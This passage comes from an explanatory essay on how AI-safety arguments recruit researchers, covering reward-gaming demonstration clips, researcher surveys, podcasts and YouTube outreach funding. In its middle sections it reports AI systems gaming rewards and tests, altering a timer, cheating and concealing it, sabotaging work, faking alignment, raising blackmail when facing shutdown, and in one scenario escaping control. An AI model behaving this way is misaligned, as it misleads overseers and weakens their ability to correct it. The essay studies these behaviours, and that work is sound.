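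Krakovna thinks a list of failures is more persuasive than a single clip, because people who hear about one failure tend to reply that the designer could easily have closed that loophole, and they are usually right. That reply is harder to make about fifty failures, each with an obvious fix that the designer missed. But the list can't show how often rewards go wrong, because nobody submits the ones that worked.

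### Hide-and-seek

In 2019 Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI released animations of small figures playing hide-and-seek among boxes, ramps and walls. Each hider earned a point when all the hiders were out of sight and lost one when a seeker could see any of them, and the seekers got the reverse. Although the figures got no reward for touching the objects, the hiders learned to build shelters out of boxes, the seekers learned to use ramps to get over the walls, and the hiders learned to put the ramps out of reach.

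According to *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula* (2019), after 380 million games the seekers learned to climb onto a box and ride it across the arena to look into the shelter. This worked because the simulator let an agent keep moving a box while standing on it. Quanta Magazine reported that the researchers "never saw it coming".

The box-riding seekers may not have gamed their objective, since their job was to see the hiders, and they did. Krakovna and colleagues describe a spectrum of unexpected solutions, from a move by DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo that astonished experts and helped it beat Lee Sedol to a robot arm that was supposed to stack a red Lego block on a blue one. The arm's designers rewarded it for the height of the red block's bottom face, so it turned the block upside down. They concede that nobody has an objective way to tell the two kinds apart. The seekers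 are somewhere in the middle, since their trick depended on an error in the simulated physics but won the game that the designers had set.

Viewers could therefore take the clip as good news. Packt Hub, a technology news site, collected comments from programmers on the forum Hacker News. The comments it printed were admiring, and one commenter wanted to see physical robots do the same. A clip like this may attract as many people to building more capable agents as to making them safe.

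### Why a clip persuades engineers

The people who built these systems were competent, and their mistakes were ordinary. A capable team looked at the boat-racing game, judged its score a reasonable measure of racing, and trained a program on it. This makes it harder to object that nobody would give a machine such a goal, as someone could about Bostrom's machine that paralyses people's faces into smiles.

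*AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) also lets engineers check the claim that AI systems can game their objectives. It provides small test environments, including a boat race on a three-by-three grid. The program receives a reward that it can game, and a hidden second score measures what the designers wanted. A student can train a standard algorithm on the grid and watch the two scores diverge.

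Most people who have trained such systems also have their own story. Lehman and colleagues think digital evolution probably surprises researchers most often when they select for something other than what they intended. They write that for years people passed these stories on by word of mouth and used them for comic relief in talks. Baker's team reported that agents often exploit a simulated environment in ways its builders didn't intend.

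Video matters here because the numbers can look like success. In another of the anecdotes, a researcher bred creatures to jump and scored them by how far their lowest block rose from the ground. Some results improved almost tenfold. When he watched the creatures, he saw that they were shaped like a long pole with a heavy head, and that they toppled over and swung their feet into the air without jumping.

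### What machine-learning researchers say persuades them

In 2022 Vael Gates and Collin Burns asked 28 researchers who had published papers at three leading machine-learning conferences to read or watch eight introductions to AI safety. Participants rated each from 1 to 7 on how much they liked it, how much they agreed with it and how informative it was. Gates and Burns published rough rankings, with some ties.

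| Author and title | Liking | Agreement | Informativeness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jacob Steinhardt, *More Is Different for AI* | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Vael Gates, *Researcher Perceptions of Current and Future AI* (talk) | 2 | Joint 2 | 2 |
| Sam Bowman, *Why I Think More NLP Researchers Should Engage with AI Safety Concerns* | Joint 3 | Joint 2 | 3 |
| John Schulman, *Frequent Arguments About Alignment* | Joint 3 | Joint 2 | Joint 4 |
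| Stuart Russell, *Of Myths and Moonshine* | Joint 3 | Joint 2 | Joint 4 |
| Paul Christiano, *Current Work in AI Alignment* (talk) | Joint 6 | Not given | Joint 4 |
| Ajeya Cotra, *Why Alignment Could Be Hard with Modern Deep Learning* | Joint 6 | Joint last | Joint 4 |
| Joe Carlsmith, *Existential Risk from Power-Seeking AI* (talk) | 8 | Joint last | 8 |

The conference authors repeatedly said they wanted to hear from AI researchers and disliked philosophical approaches and an emphasis on fear or extinction. They wanted realism and empirical evidence instead of speculation. Gates and Burns noted that Christiano, Cotra and Carlsmith, who did badly, were well liked within effective altruism.

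A clip such as the boat race seems to meet all of these demands, but it wasn't among the eight items, so the study is only indirect evidence for the clips. The study also measured approval, and readers may most approve of material that challenges them least. Commenters noted that Steinhardt's posts barely mention alignment, whereas Cotra and Carlsmith argue directly that AI could be catastrophic. One guessed that a typical researcher would read Steinhardt and carry on as before. All 28 people also saw the items in the same order, and they could easily tell that Gates, whose talk came second, was one of the people running the study.

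Gates had interviewed 97 AI researchers earlier that year, almost all of them chosen from conference submissions. About three-quarters had heard of AI safety, but only 39% in an early summary, or 41% in the full analysis, had heard of AI alignment. The interviewees disagreed about whether highly capable systems would fail to do what their designers intended and whether such systems would resist being switched off.

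Gates asked 55 researchers about working on alignment, and 13 were potentially interested. Almost all of the 13 said they would need to learn more, or would need a specific research question or some incentive. Some of the others said they would first have to see examples of the problem in current systems, which is the best evidence that demonstrations could matter for recruitment.

Gates wrote to the interviewees again five to six months later, and nearly all of them replied. Fifty-one percent said the interview had had a lasting effect on their beliefs, and 15% said it had led them to do something new at work. These are self-reports about a long private conversation, and there was no comparison group. Interviewees may also have answered generously because they liked the interviewer.

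Reading seems to have had less effect in Severin Field's *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025). Field surveyed 111 researchers, engineers and graduate students, about a tenth of those he had emailed. Each rated nine statements about AI risk before and after reading one of four short texts, assigned at random. Three of the texts were warnings, including Russell's essay from the Gates and Burns study, and the fourth was a news article that didn't mention extinction. Concern rose slightly, but not by enough to rule out chance. A plausible explanation is that conversation works better than reading, but the two results don't prove it, because Field's measure was stricter than Gates's.

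Field also asked respondents how well they knew AI safety terms. He writes in his abstract that only 21% had heard of instrumental convergence, but in his results 21% is the share who knew it well or fairly well. Another 63% had never heard of it or had only heard the name. People who knew the term better were less likely to think that catastrophic risks are overstated, and Field suggests that some scepticism comes from unfamiliarity. The correlation was weak, at −0.23, so familiarity would account for only about 5% of the variation in answers. The causation may also run the other way, since people who already worry about AI have more reason to learn the terms, and about one in eleven respondents worked in AI safety.

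Karanam's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* reports on a much larger survey, in which a University College London project asked AI researchers in more than 90 countries what worried them most. Only 3.4% of the 3,718 answers concerned existential risk, and 4.0% concerned alignment and control. Malicious use was the most common concern at 10.6%, followed by misuse, misinformation and the effect on jobs.

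The question asked for the biggest worry, so someone who thinks extinction has a 5% chance may well have written about fake news. Still, most of the answers near the top describe what people will do with AI that works. The boat illustrates a different problem, AI that doesn't do what its builders wanted, and most of these researchers seem to worry more about other things.

### Is it only a bug?

A sceptic can accept everything in the clips and still see no danger, reasoning that the program exploited a badly written reward and an engineer can write a better one. Several researchers whom Gates interviewed argued similarly that developers wouldn't give an advanced system an objective that caused such trouble, or that testing would catch the problem before release.

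Lehman and colleagues' anecdotes give this view some support. Sims stopped his creatures from falling over by letting them settle before he measured their speed. The teams evolving program repairs tightened their tests and eventually got working programs. Ofria also succeeded, on his third attempt.

William Punch worked with physicists who wanted to find arrangements of carbon atoms with very low energy. An evolutionary algorithm scored arrangements using the physicists' model of the forces between atoms, and it got an excellent score by putting every atom at the same point in space. The physicists corrected the model and ran it again, but the new results broke another physical law, and at that point they ended the collaboration.

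Krakovna and colleagues argue that better algorithms make objective gaming worse, because they find loopholes that weaker ones would miss. They also argue that bugs in simulators matter in the real world. A system that manages traffic could exploit a security flaw in the road network's software, because its designers had implicitly assumed the software was secure.

In 2018 this was largely a prediction, and the programs in the clips were small. Reports from 2025 and 2026 describe the same behaviour in some of the most capable systems of the time. According to Longterm Wiki's *Reward Hacking*, the non-profit METR found it in 1–2% of attempts by OpenAI's model o3, and the rate was 43 times higher when the model could see how METR would score its work. In one case o3 altered the timer that measured its performance. The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests*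 reports that this later model cheated at the highest rate of any publicly tested model. It exploited bugs in the test environment, extracted hidden solutions and then tried to conceal what it had done.

METR could hardly measure GPT-5.6 Sol's abilities because of the model's attempts at cheating. METR estimated that the model could handle tasks of either 11.3 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how it treated those attempts, and considered neither figure reliable. OpenAI had a similar difficulty with the boat, whose score did not show how well it could race.

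MIRI's *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026) adds that current agents often write down their reasoning about how to fool whoever is grading them, sometimes while quoting an instruction not to. MIRI has a stake in this conclusion because it wants a halt to the development of more powerful AI, but the companies' own documents also support it. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) has a section on models that reason about how someone will grade or reward them. It also warns that the model may be unreliable in other settings even if no failure has been observed.

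A digest of Anthropic's own tests, also called *Reward Hacking*, covers coding problems that had no honest solution. Claude Mythos Preview cheated on 37.5% of them, and on 20% when Anthropic told it not to. The figures for the earlier Claude Opus 4.6 were 45% and 37.5%. Instructions and better training help, but cheating that persists after an explicit request not to cheat is hard to describe as an overlooked bug.

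Each loophole is an ordinary error with an ordinary fix, as sceptics say. But companies have strong commercial reasons to stop AI systems from gaming their objectives and still haven't managed to, so the sceptics seem wrong to conclude that developers will have solved the problem by the time it matters.

The boat threatened no one, partly because its failure was so easy to see. To be dangerous, a system would also have to misbehave outside the task on which it learned to cheat, in ways people couldn't notice or undo. GPT-5.6 Sol's attempts at concealment are relevant to the second condition. On the first, Longterm Wiki summarises 2025 Anthropic research in which models that had learned to game their training rewards went on to misbehave more widely, sabotaging work in 12% of cases and pretending to share their developers' aims in 50%. A change to the training instructions removed 75–90% of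 this wider misbehaviour. Researchers still dispute how rewards affect a trained system's goals, and none of the clips can settle that.

### Recruits or arguments

No published survey seems to have counted the people who entered alignment because of one of these clips. Comments on Krakovna's list suggest that most of its users were already convinced. One wrote on LessWrong that before the list, they often had to make up an example mid-conversation without being sure it had ever happened. With the list, they could cite real cases and point doubters to the original sources. Another enjoyed the examples but thought the point so obvious that it was hard to see why anyone needed convincing.

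The clips have also been useful for research, and Krakovna used her examples to separate two problems. In reward gaming, the designers chose the wrong thing to reward, as with the boat. In reward tampering, the system exploits a fault in how they implemented or stored the reward. She wrote then that there were no real cases of a program taking control of its own reward, probably because programs could do so little at the time. A model that alters the timer measuring its performance comes much closer to doing so.

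The people who made the clips were already in the field. Amodei had co-written *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* months before the boat post, and Krakovna was already working on safety at DeepMind. This suggests that the clips mainly gave existing researchers a better argument. They may also have recruited some people, especially engineers who recognised a failure from their own work and went looking for the reason. Krakovna estimated that she spent about ten hours on her list in roughly its first year and a half, so it would have been worth the effort even if it recruited only a few people.

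## Podcasts

Podcast interviews often last two hours, far longer than a short video clip. Sam Harris's *Making Sense* covers philosophy, politics and religion as well as AI, so listeners may hear about a new subject while following a host they already like. *The 80,000 Hours Podcast* has featured guests describing their jobs and how they got them, which is most useful to people already worried about AI. Daniel Filan's *AXRP* is for people closer to the research. In Filan's own survey, paid researchers said they would recommend it to one another but not to newcomers.

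On the *Dwarkesh Podcast*, Dwarkesh Patel interviews historians as well as AI researchers and company heads, so a programmer who came for the history may hear a long argument about alignment. Nathan Labenz's *The Cognitive Revolution* suits people who already build or use AI systems. The Future of Life Institute's podcast is more like *AXRP*, though easier for a beginner. The institute published a detailed interview about *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*. The show notes for 80,000 Hours' *Jan Leike on how to become a machine learning alignment researcher* link to that interview, so a listener could go from career advice to an explanation of the paper and then to the paper itself. No published survey seems to have counted the alignment researchers who came in through any of these shows.

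### What the surveys say about Harris

William MacAskill, a co-founder of effective altruism, appeared on Harris's podcast in 2016 and again in 2020. According to *The most successful EA podcast of all time*, a post on the EA Forum, Harris responded to the first conversation by pledging $3,500 a month to a malaria charity. After the second, he joined Giving What We Can and pledged 10% of the profits from his meditation app. Both episodes seem to have produced a jump in Giving What We Can's membership.

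Survey data show two similar peaks in recruitment to effective altruism through podcasts. In the 2019 EA Survey, podcast recruits were most common among people who had joined the movement around 2016. Moss, Schmiess and Reinstein's *EA Survey 2020* found that 15.2% of those who joined in 2020 first heard of effective altruism through a podcast, nearly as many as through 80,000 Hours (16.5%) or a personal contact (17.1%). About 59% of the podcast listeners credited Harris.

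The peaks coincide with particular broadcasts, so they are stronger evidence of cause than most of the evidence for books and videos. But MacAskill and Harris were mainly promoting effective giving. Harris has also interviewed Russell about AI, and Hyvärinen's Slack contacts mentioned that episode, but the EA Survey can't show how many of Harris's listeners went on to work on alignment.

Among all respondents to the 2020 EA Survey, about 7% had first heard of the movement through a podcast. Among the people Open Philanthropy surveyed that year, only about 2% had first encountered the ideas that way. Rose attributed the difference to the small number of newcomers in his sample. Most of his respondents had become involved years before the 2020 Harris episode.

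The EA Survey's figures support him, since only 3% of its respondents who joined before 2017 had come through a podcast. The remaining gap is small, because 2% of Open Philanthropy's 217 respondents is about four people and 3% would be six or seven. Rose also put MacAskill's podcast interviews under a separate label for his work, so the two surveys may have counted podcasts slightly differently.

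Another possibility is that podcast listeners tend to be less committed, and so less likely to end up on a list of promising people. In the 2020 EA Survey, podcasts were a more common first source among less engaged respondents, although newcomers of every kind are less engaged. One of the survey's researchers later compared the 2019 and 2020 editions and saw signs that people who joined through podcasts from about 2014 to 2017 were dropping out of the sample, while the share who came through personal contacts held steadier. These are only shares of a total, but the pattern is what we'd expect if personal contacts keep people involved better than podcasts do.

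In a comment on Sleegers and Moss's *EA Survey 2022*, one of the researchers described the people who had come to effective altruism through Harris. Of 144, 125 were men, and the median age was 28, so many were old enough to have a career to switch from. The researcher counted 79 as highly engaged and 66 as less engaged.

By 2024 the survey had 136 respondents who had first heard of effective altruism through a podcast. Of these, 50.7% named Harris, followed by Tim Ferriss's show (8.8%), *Rationally Speaking* (7.4%) and Ezra Klein's podcast (5.1%). None of these shows is mainly about AI. Another 13.2% didn't name a show. Excluding them, Harris's share was about 58%, much the same as in 2020.

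Podcasts were a less common first source among people who joined after 2022 than among those who joined between 2015 and 2022. The true drop may be larger if podcast recruits leave sooner than others, because fewer of them would remain in the earlier groups. The data don't show why the share fell. 80,000 Hours introduced nearly a quarter of the newest group, which left a smaller share for every other source. Podcast recruitment also depends heavily on one host, so it will rise and fall with his choice of guests.

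Very few people in these surveys said they had first heard of the movement through *The 80,000 Hours Podcast*, as we'd expect of a show about careers, though some of its listeners may have ticked the separate box for 80,000 Hours. When the 2024 survey asked what had been important for getting involved, 22.8% of highly engaged respondents and 16.5% of less engaged ones ticked podcasts. Some podcasts may therefore matter more after people first hear of the movement, although highly engaged people probably also listen to more of them.

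### Six weeks of preparation

*PhD or programming?* (Wiblin and Harris, 2018) is one of the most practical of these career episodes. Robert Wiblin, with Keiran Harris as producer, interviewed two engineers who had each left a PhD. Catherine Olsson worked at Google Brain, one of Google's AI research groups. Daniel Ziegler had just joined OpenAI's safety team as its first research engineer, a role that involves building and testing the systems that researchers propose.

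Ziegler had heard more and more about AI through effective altruism and was already concerned about it when he started a PhD in machine learning at Stanford. But he had little background in machine learning and no research idea that he thought would make much difference. He went on leave after two weeks. Some months later he decided to apply for engineering jobs, where he could help with whichever research plan he judged best instead of having to invent his own.

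Ziegler asked Dario Amodei, who led the OpenAI team, how to prepare. Amodei sent him a list of about 50 papers on deep reinforcement learning, which combines learning from reward with large neural networks. Over six weeks, Ziegler and a housemate read 20 to 30 of them, at one or two a day, and rebuilt a handful of the algorithms. OpenAI and MIRI both offered Ziegler a job.

Olsson wrote a guide to go with the episode, 80,000 Hours' *ML engineering for AI safety & robustness* (2018), which turns his experience into steps:

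1. Check the basic requirements, which are a technical degree or similar experience, programming good enough to pass a Google interview, and usually a willingness to move to London or the San Francisco Bay Area. Some safety teams will hire a good programmer at this point.
2. Read two engineers' accounts of debugging machine-learning programs, to find out whether the daily work appeals.
3. Take an introductory online course, if possible as part of an existing job.
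4. Pick a subfield that a particular team works on, read a few dozen of its main papers and rebuild several of the algorithms. Send the team the plan first and ask for corrections.
5. Apply.

She estimated that the fourth step would take at least 200 hours, which is five weeks of full-time work or 20 weeks at ten hours a week.

Olsson told Wiblin that the ideas in *Superintelligence* and similar introductions are "quite far removed from the actual work that's being done", and that newcomers should start closing the gap. She advised replacing the goal "learn reinforcement learning", which nobody can finish, with a task such as getting a particular algorithm to play Atari games, so that learners can tell whether they have succeeded. She also suggested showing the plan to someone who already does the job, who would probably cross out half of it. In her experience, people who set out to read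 twelve books on AI safety often end up prepared for no job in particular.

Ziegler described the work in enough detail for programmers to know whether they would like it. He and his housemate tested each algorithm on an easy problem and then on harder ones. They spent a week on one fault, in which a function in TensorFlow, Google's software for building neural networks, silently failed to pass back the signal used to adjust the network. They found it by turning up a setting that should have made the program behave more randomly. Nothing changed, so they knew the setting wasn't connected to anything. In another case, how they prepared the images from the Atari games mattered more than the bugs in their code.

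He also explained what he was building at OpenAI. It is hard to write a formula that rewards a simulated robot for doing a backflip, so the team showed people pairs of short clips and asked which looked more like a backflip. After a few hundred answers, the system had learned a reward that worked better than the formula. The team was starting to apply the same idea to language. A listener who had seen the boat-racing clip would have recognised the problem and learned that engineers had paid jobs working on it.

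### How far the example generalises

Ziegler and Olsson were careful about how much their success proved. Ziegler said his knowledge was still shaky after the six weeks, he and his housemate had sometimes worked 12 hours a day, and he could afford to spend months trying. He and Olsson had both studied at MIT. Olsson left her PhD just when OpenAI needed people like her, and she told listeners not to discount luck. Asked what fraction of software developers could make a similar move, she went "out on a limb" and said most, but Ziegler doubted that many people had tried his method. A couple of good engineers who did trials with his team found machine learning too painful and gave up.

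Olsson also switched careers before she developed most of her concern about AI, whereas explainers assume the concern comes first. She applied to OpenAI because she wanted faster, more collaborative work than her PhD offered, and because she was curious why friends of hers were worried about AI. She became much more worried after she arrived. A persuasive book might have made little difference to whether she took the job.

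Public accounts from listeners who followed the steps are hard to find, but people who change jobs rarely write about it, so some may have followed them. At least one later reading list for people considering alignment careers included Olsson's guide, so the advice also spread outside the podcast, and some people who used it may never have heard the episode.

The job market has changed too. In 2018 OpenAI's safety team had about six people and was hiring as fast as it could find good candidates. According to a February 2022 update to the guide, the need for engineers seemed even greater, and applicants needed less knowledge of AI safety, than the original had implied. The spring 2026 review of hiring projected far more fellowship graduates than technical jobs. The podcast still covers quick routes, and an episode with 80,000 Hours co-founder Benjamin Todd, recorded in May 2026, has a chapter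 called "How to break into AI safety in 3 months".

An earlier interview with Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind suggests how likely people with good help are to find alignment jobs. Nanda had mentored 50 junior researchers, and seven of them worked at major AI companies when 80,000 Hours published the episode. Others may have taken alignment jobs elsewhere, so seven is a minimum, but a podcast listener starting alone doesn't have a well-known mentor.

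### Who counts the career changes

80,000 Hours has collected its own evidence on whether it changes careers. At the start of the Olsson and Ziegler episode, Wiblin asked listeners to fill in the organisation's annual impact survey if the podcast, website or coaching had affected their plans. He said that donors needed to know it was changing careers, and that 80,000 Hours wouldn't exist without stories of career changes.

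In its annual review for 2018, 80,000 Hours reported "plan changes" and a points total that gave more weight to the changes it thought would do more good. The review acknowledged that the total fell that year and discussed why. Still, the answers came from people who felt helped enough to fill in a form, and the organisation's own staff scored them. The points also cover every kind of career, and there doesn't seem to be a public count of alignment researchers who credit the podcast in particular.

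Open Philanthropy's surveys provide some outside evidence, though it has also been a major funder of 80,000 Hours. In its 2023 survey of what had made people interested in working on global catastrophic risks, 80,000 Hours was among the leading influences. 80,000 Hours cited this result when explaining why it wanted to expand the podcast team. Some of that influence must have come from its website and advisers rather than the podcast, and many people use more than one of these.

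80,000 Hours (2025) reported that people spent 30% more hours with its material in 2024 than in 2022, and more than twice as many hours in part of 2025 as in all of 2024, mostly because of its videos. To learn how many careers the podcast changes, 80,000 Hours would have to follow up with listeners who never fill in its survey.

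## Animated and mass-audience videos since 2022

One video probably accounts for much of 80,000 Hours' audience growth in 2025. That July, the organisation released Floyd's *We're Not Ready for Superintelligence* (2025) on a new YouTube channel, AI in Context. The team expected 15,000 to 50,000 views. By March 2026 the video had passed ten million, as Messinger and Floyd reported in *New Video* (2026).

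For most of the previous decade, Robert Miles was almost the only person making this kind of video. Since about 2022, animation studios, campaign groups and large donors have joined him, and YouTube recommends their work to millions of people who never searched for AI risk. The audience is now far larger, but a smaller share of it could become alignment researchers.

### Who makes the videos and who pays

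Rational Animations is a specialist channel that makes animated films about AI, rationality and effective altruism. Its team told Marcus Abramovitch, who was comparing channels, that it had spent about $4.4 million. The other channels in his comparison had spent less than that combined.

Most of Rational Animations' money came from Open Philanthropy. The funder's first two grants, worth $285,000, followed a call for outreach projects that would enlarge the community of people working to reduce global catastrophic risks. The size of the next grant is less clear. Open Philanthropy's *Rational Animations — Video Animation Costs* gives €2.74 million over two years, while Good Ventures' page of the same name (2024) gives half that. Good Ventures funds much of Open Philanthropy's giving, and its page may be older.

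Kurzgesagt, a German studio, makes animated science videos for a general audience, only a few of which concern AI. Its 17-minute *A.I. – Humanity's Final Invention?* (2024) argues, much like Bostrom's comparison with gorillas, that humans took control of the planet through intelligence and may lose it by building something more intelligent. Open Philanthropy's *Kurzgesagt — Video Creation and Translation* records a contract worth about €2.4 million over two years for videos on effective altruism and humanity's long-run future. But the studio credits the learning company Brilliant as the AI video's sponsor, so the contract may not have paid for it. Kurzgesagt returned to AI in October 2025 to warn about the flood of fake material online, which FlowingData's *Unreliable library of human knowledge* (2025) describes.

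Drew Spartz makes the channel Species, formerly called AI Species. He told Abramovitch that it had cost about $200,000, half of which was the value of his own time. It had more than 300,000 subscribers by April 2026. According to Social Discovery's *Species*, the channel releases a video roughly every four weeks, averaging 18 minutes. Its video *The First 48 Hours of an AI Civil War* came out in May 2026.

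ControlAI, a British campaign group, pays established creators to cover the subject. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity* (2026), all the videos on the group's own channel in 2025 and 2026 had received just over 8,000 views, while an episode of the science show SciShow that it sponsored received 1.8 million. Hank Green, who makes SciShow, accepted the sponsorship without being persuaded of ControlAI's main claim, and told the paper that he leaned towards thinking it "silly to think AI would kill us".

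Donors now also train new presenters. The Future of Life Institute had funded 30 media projects by April 2026. That July nearly 60 people moved to a Berkeley conference centre for a month-long bootcamp, which MIRI helped to fund. According to Transformer's *Plz Don't Kill Us*, participants had to post a short video every day or leave, but the videos could be about almost anything.

### AI 2027 on screen

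The ten-million-view video retells *AI 2027*, an online scenario by former OpenAI employee Daniel Kokotajlo, blogger Scott Alexander and several colleagues. In their story, AI systems take over AI research during 2027. Each generation then helps design the next, the crossover Bostrom described, and progress speeds up sharply. American and Chinese developers are racing, so neither side wants to stop when its systems show signs of having goals of their own. In one of the story's two endings, the AI escapes control and wipes out humanity. In the other, the leading developer slows down in time, but a small group of people ends up with enormous power.

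Floyd used a board game to make the events easier to follow. Messinger (2025), in *Retrospective and Learnings from AI in Context's First Two Videos*, put the video's cost at about $160,000, including about 450 hours of staff time. By December 2025 people had watched it for about 1.4 million hours, nearly twice the total for Miles's own channel since 2017.

The subject probably explains much of this success, since the BBC World Service's film about the same scenario also did unusually well. Chana Messinger, who runs the video programme, also credits the story, because people keep watching to find out how it ends. In the 80,000 Hours podcast episode *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2025?*, the presenter thought that the huge coverage of *AI 2027* had "definitely shifted the vibes".

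In a critique, Matt Reardon objected mainly that the video didn't make an argument. In the EA Forum discussion of Messinger's retrospective, someone complained that it lacked important caveats about the scenario. Another viewer, commenting on the channel's launch post, *80,000 Hours is producing AI in Context*, felt dread and a sense that nothing could be done, and pointed out that current students would graduate after 2027. This last complaint matters most for recruitment, since a student who expects the crisis next year has little reason to begin a PhD.

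Floyd ended the video with suggestions for what viewers could do. The average view lasted only about ten minutes, or 29% of the video, so although some people watched all of it, many must have left before the suggestions.

The channel's second video was about Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, which had briefly called itself "MechaHitler" in July 2025. The video passed three million views. For the third, in March 2026, Messinger and Floyd wanted to present the whole case for concern at least once. They adapted the fictional scenario from Yudkowsky and Soares's *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, and Floyd interviewed Soares for five hours. They also included people who disagreed about the book, among them Dean Ball, a former AI adviser to Donald Trump. The team built a web page to direct viewers to further reading, training or jobs. By May the video had more than a million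 views, according to 80,000 Hours' *Open position* (2026). One commenter thought it too technical for a general audience, though that may help if the aim is to find researchers.

YouTube channels also have to attract clicks. *How AI in Context approaches thumbnails* explains that the team makes dozens of thumbnails (the still images that advertise a video) for each release, mostly after it is out, and keeps the ones that attract viewers. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer, one of Spartz's videos covered a test in which an Anthropic chatbot, facing shutdown, raised the idea of blackmail. The video did poorly at first. He then replaced "blackmail" in the title with "murder", based on a detail he had found deep in Anthropic's paper, and the video reached ten million views. The detail was real, but a programmer who clicks on "murder" and finds a laboratory test may be less inclined to trust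 the next video.

Petr Lebedev of Palisade Research, a non-profit that studies how AI systems evade human control, built a long video around a single idea, which *New video from Palisade Research* states as "AIs aren't programmed, they're grown". Neither Miles's stamp collector example nor Urban's Turry story includes this idea.

### Minutes per dollar

In September 2025 Abramovitch and Austin Chen published what seems to be the first public comparison of these channels by cost. Their basic unit is the viewer-minute, one minute of a video watched by one person. They multiplied each channel's total by three weights and divided by what the channel had cost:

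quality-adjusted minutes per dollar = viewer-minutes × audience × fidelity × message ÷ cost

- **Audience** is 1 for someone picked at random from the world's population, and higher for people with more influence, money or relevant talent.
- **Fidelity** measures how well a video gets an important idea across, and the average Miles video scores 1. Someone who would swap four minutes of another video for one minute of Miles should give the other video 0.25.
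- **Message** runs from −1 to 1, depending on how closely the video's message matches what the person doing the calculation wants viewers to hear.

For Miles, Abramovitch multiplied each video's views by its length and assumed people watched a third of it, which gave about 31.6 million minutes watched. He put the cost at $1 million, for ten years of work at $100,000 a year. He set the audience weight at 12, largely because the people he had questioned in San Francisco all named Miles first. With the other two weights at 1, the result is 31.6 million × 12 ÷ $1 million, or about 379 quality-adjusted minutes per dollar.

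Rational Animations came eighth. It had the most views of any channel, but its audience weight was only 4, and no channel except Miles's seems to have got more than 0.5 for fidelity. A minute of its films therefore counted for at most 2 weighted minutes, compared with 12 for a minute of Miles's videos. The studio had spent $4.4 million, so it would have needed about 830 million viewer-minutes to match his 379 weighted minutes per dollar.

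Rational Animations ranked low because it had spent a great deal. The weights weren't the reason, since it was also eighth on unweighted viewer-minutes per dollar. Miles's score is much more sensitive to the inputs.

| Change to the estimate for Miles | Viewer-minutes | Cost | Audience weight | Quality-adjusted minutes per dollar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 31.6 million | $1 million | 12 | 379 |
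| Same audience weight as Rational Animations | 31.6 million | $1 million | 4 | 126 |
| No audience weight | 31.6 million | $1 million | 1 | 32 |
| Miles's own figure for his channel | 46.4 million | $1 million | 12 | 557 |
| Computerphile videos on AI included | 143.7 million | $1 million | 12 | 1,724 |
| Computerphile included, grants as the only cost | 143.7 million | $0.3 million | 12 | 5,747 |

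Miles supplied the corrections behind the last three rows after the estimate came out, including that his grants totaled only about $300,000. Abramovitch's higher cost figure includes the value of unpaid time, which is sensible because someone who works unpaid this year may need a salary next year. But adding the Computerphile minutes without Computerphile's costs overstates Miles's cost-effectiveness.

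Miles's videos get 32 minutes of viewing per dollar, only about four times the roughly 8 minutes Abramovitch estimated for paid YouTube advertising, so the case for funding him depends on who is watching. Abramovitch defended the audience weight of 12 by noting that the average American has about seven times the world's average income, and that trading firms pay heavily to advertise on mathematics channels with modest audiences. A funder looking for future researchers might reasonably use a higher weight, but one looking for voters would have no reason to.

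Trazzi, whose own channels did badly, found errors in the data. Abramovitch had understated the viewing time of Trazzi's TikTok clips by a factor of about ten. He had also credited the Future of Life Institute's podcast with 17 million views that belonged to the institute's whole channel, most of them for short films on subjects such as nuclear war. The podcast had about one million. Trazzi also doubted that people watch a third of a podcast, since his most-viewed interviews averaged 12%.

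The argument about TikTok continued after the data were corrected. By Trazzi's figures for viewing time and Abramovitch's for cost, the clips got 160 viewer-minutes per dollar. Abramovitch's combined weight of 0.1 reduces that to 16, while Trazzi's weight of 1 leaves it unchanged. Trazzi had first proposed a weight of 2 but halved it after another commenter objected.

Other readers questioned using viewer-minutes as the unit. If 100 million people watch a two-minute introduction, the total is 200 million viewer-minutes, while four million people watching for an hour produce 240 million. One commenter preferred the larger audience, because a person's first minute on a subject probably has more effect than their hundredth. Abramovitch replied that hardly anyone acts on a one-minute clip. Another reader, Michael Dickens, ranked the channels by views per dollar. Trazzi's TikTok clips came first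 with 217, followed by AI in Context with 36, Miles with 7 and Rational Animations with 5. Chen had said they were more confident in the relative rankings than in the value of a quality-adjusted minute, but the rankings change with almost every choice about how to measure the videos.

### Emails to representatives

Trazzi's main objection was that minutes are the wrong measure if the aim is to get people to act. He cited Siliconversations, a small channel that released *This 17-Second Trick Could Stop AI From Killing You* in May 2025. The trick was a ControlAI tool that lets people email their political representatives about AI risk in 17 seconds. The video had led to more than 2,000 emails when it had at most 80,000 views, or at least one email for every 40 views.

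Rational Animations also made a video with ControlAI, in which AI systems gradually take over more of the work of building AI until they design systems beyond human understanding. In the script, *RA x ControlAI video*, no single day marks the change, because people keep handing over control as long as the systems are faster and cheaper. The video had 1.4 million views, about 18 times as many as the Siliconversations video. At the same rate of emails per view, it would have produced around 35,000 emails, but Trazzi heard from people at both organisations that it had produced far fewer than 2,000.

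He thought the requests explained the difference. Siliconversations spent the whole video urging people to send the email, whereas Rational Animations explained the danger and asked for action at the end. The audiences probably differed too, since regular viewers of a small channel may be more willing to do what its presenter asks. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of the Rational Animations announcement objected even to the request at the end. He would have preferred general advice, because people's view of a video tied to one campaign group will change with that group's reputation.

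Trazzi proposed multiplying views by the share of viewers who act, but he admitted that this could be short-sighted. An email takes 17 seconds and a career change takes years, so his measure would favour videos that ask for quick actions. He suggested comparing channels only with others that have the same aim, such as introducing people to the subject, persuading them to act, or informing people who already work in the field.

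He also wanted original work to get extra credit. Suzy Shepherd's short film *Writing Doom*, which she wrote herself, had about 500,000 views and, by Trazzi's estimate, cost less than $20,000. Someone who has already seen four videos about *AI 2027* will probably learn more from her film than from a fifth video on the subject.

### What the public makes of the arguments

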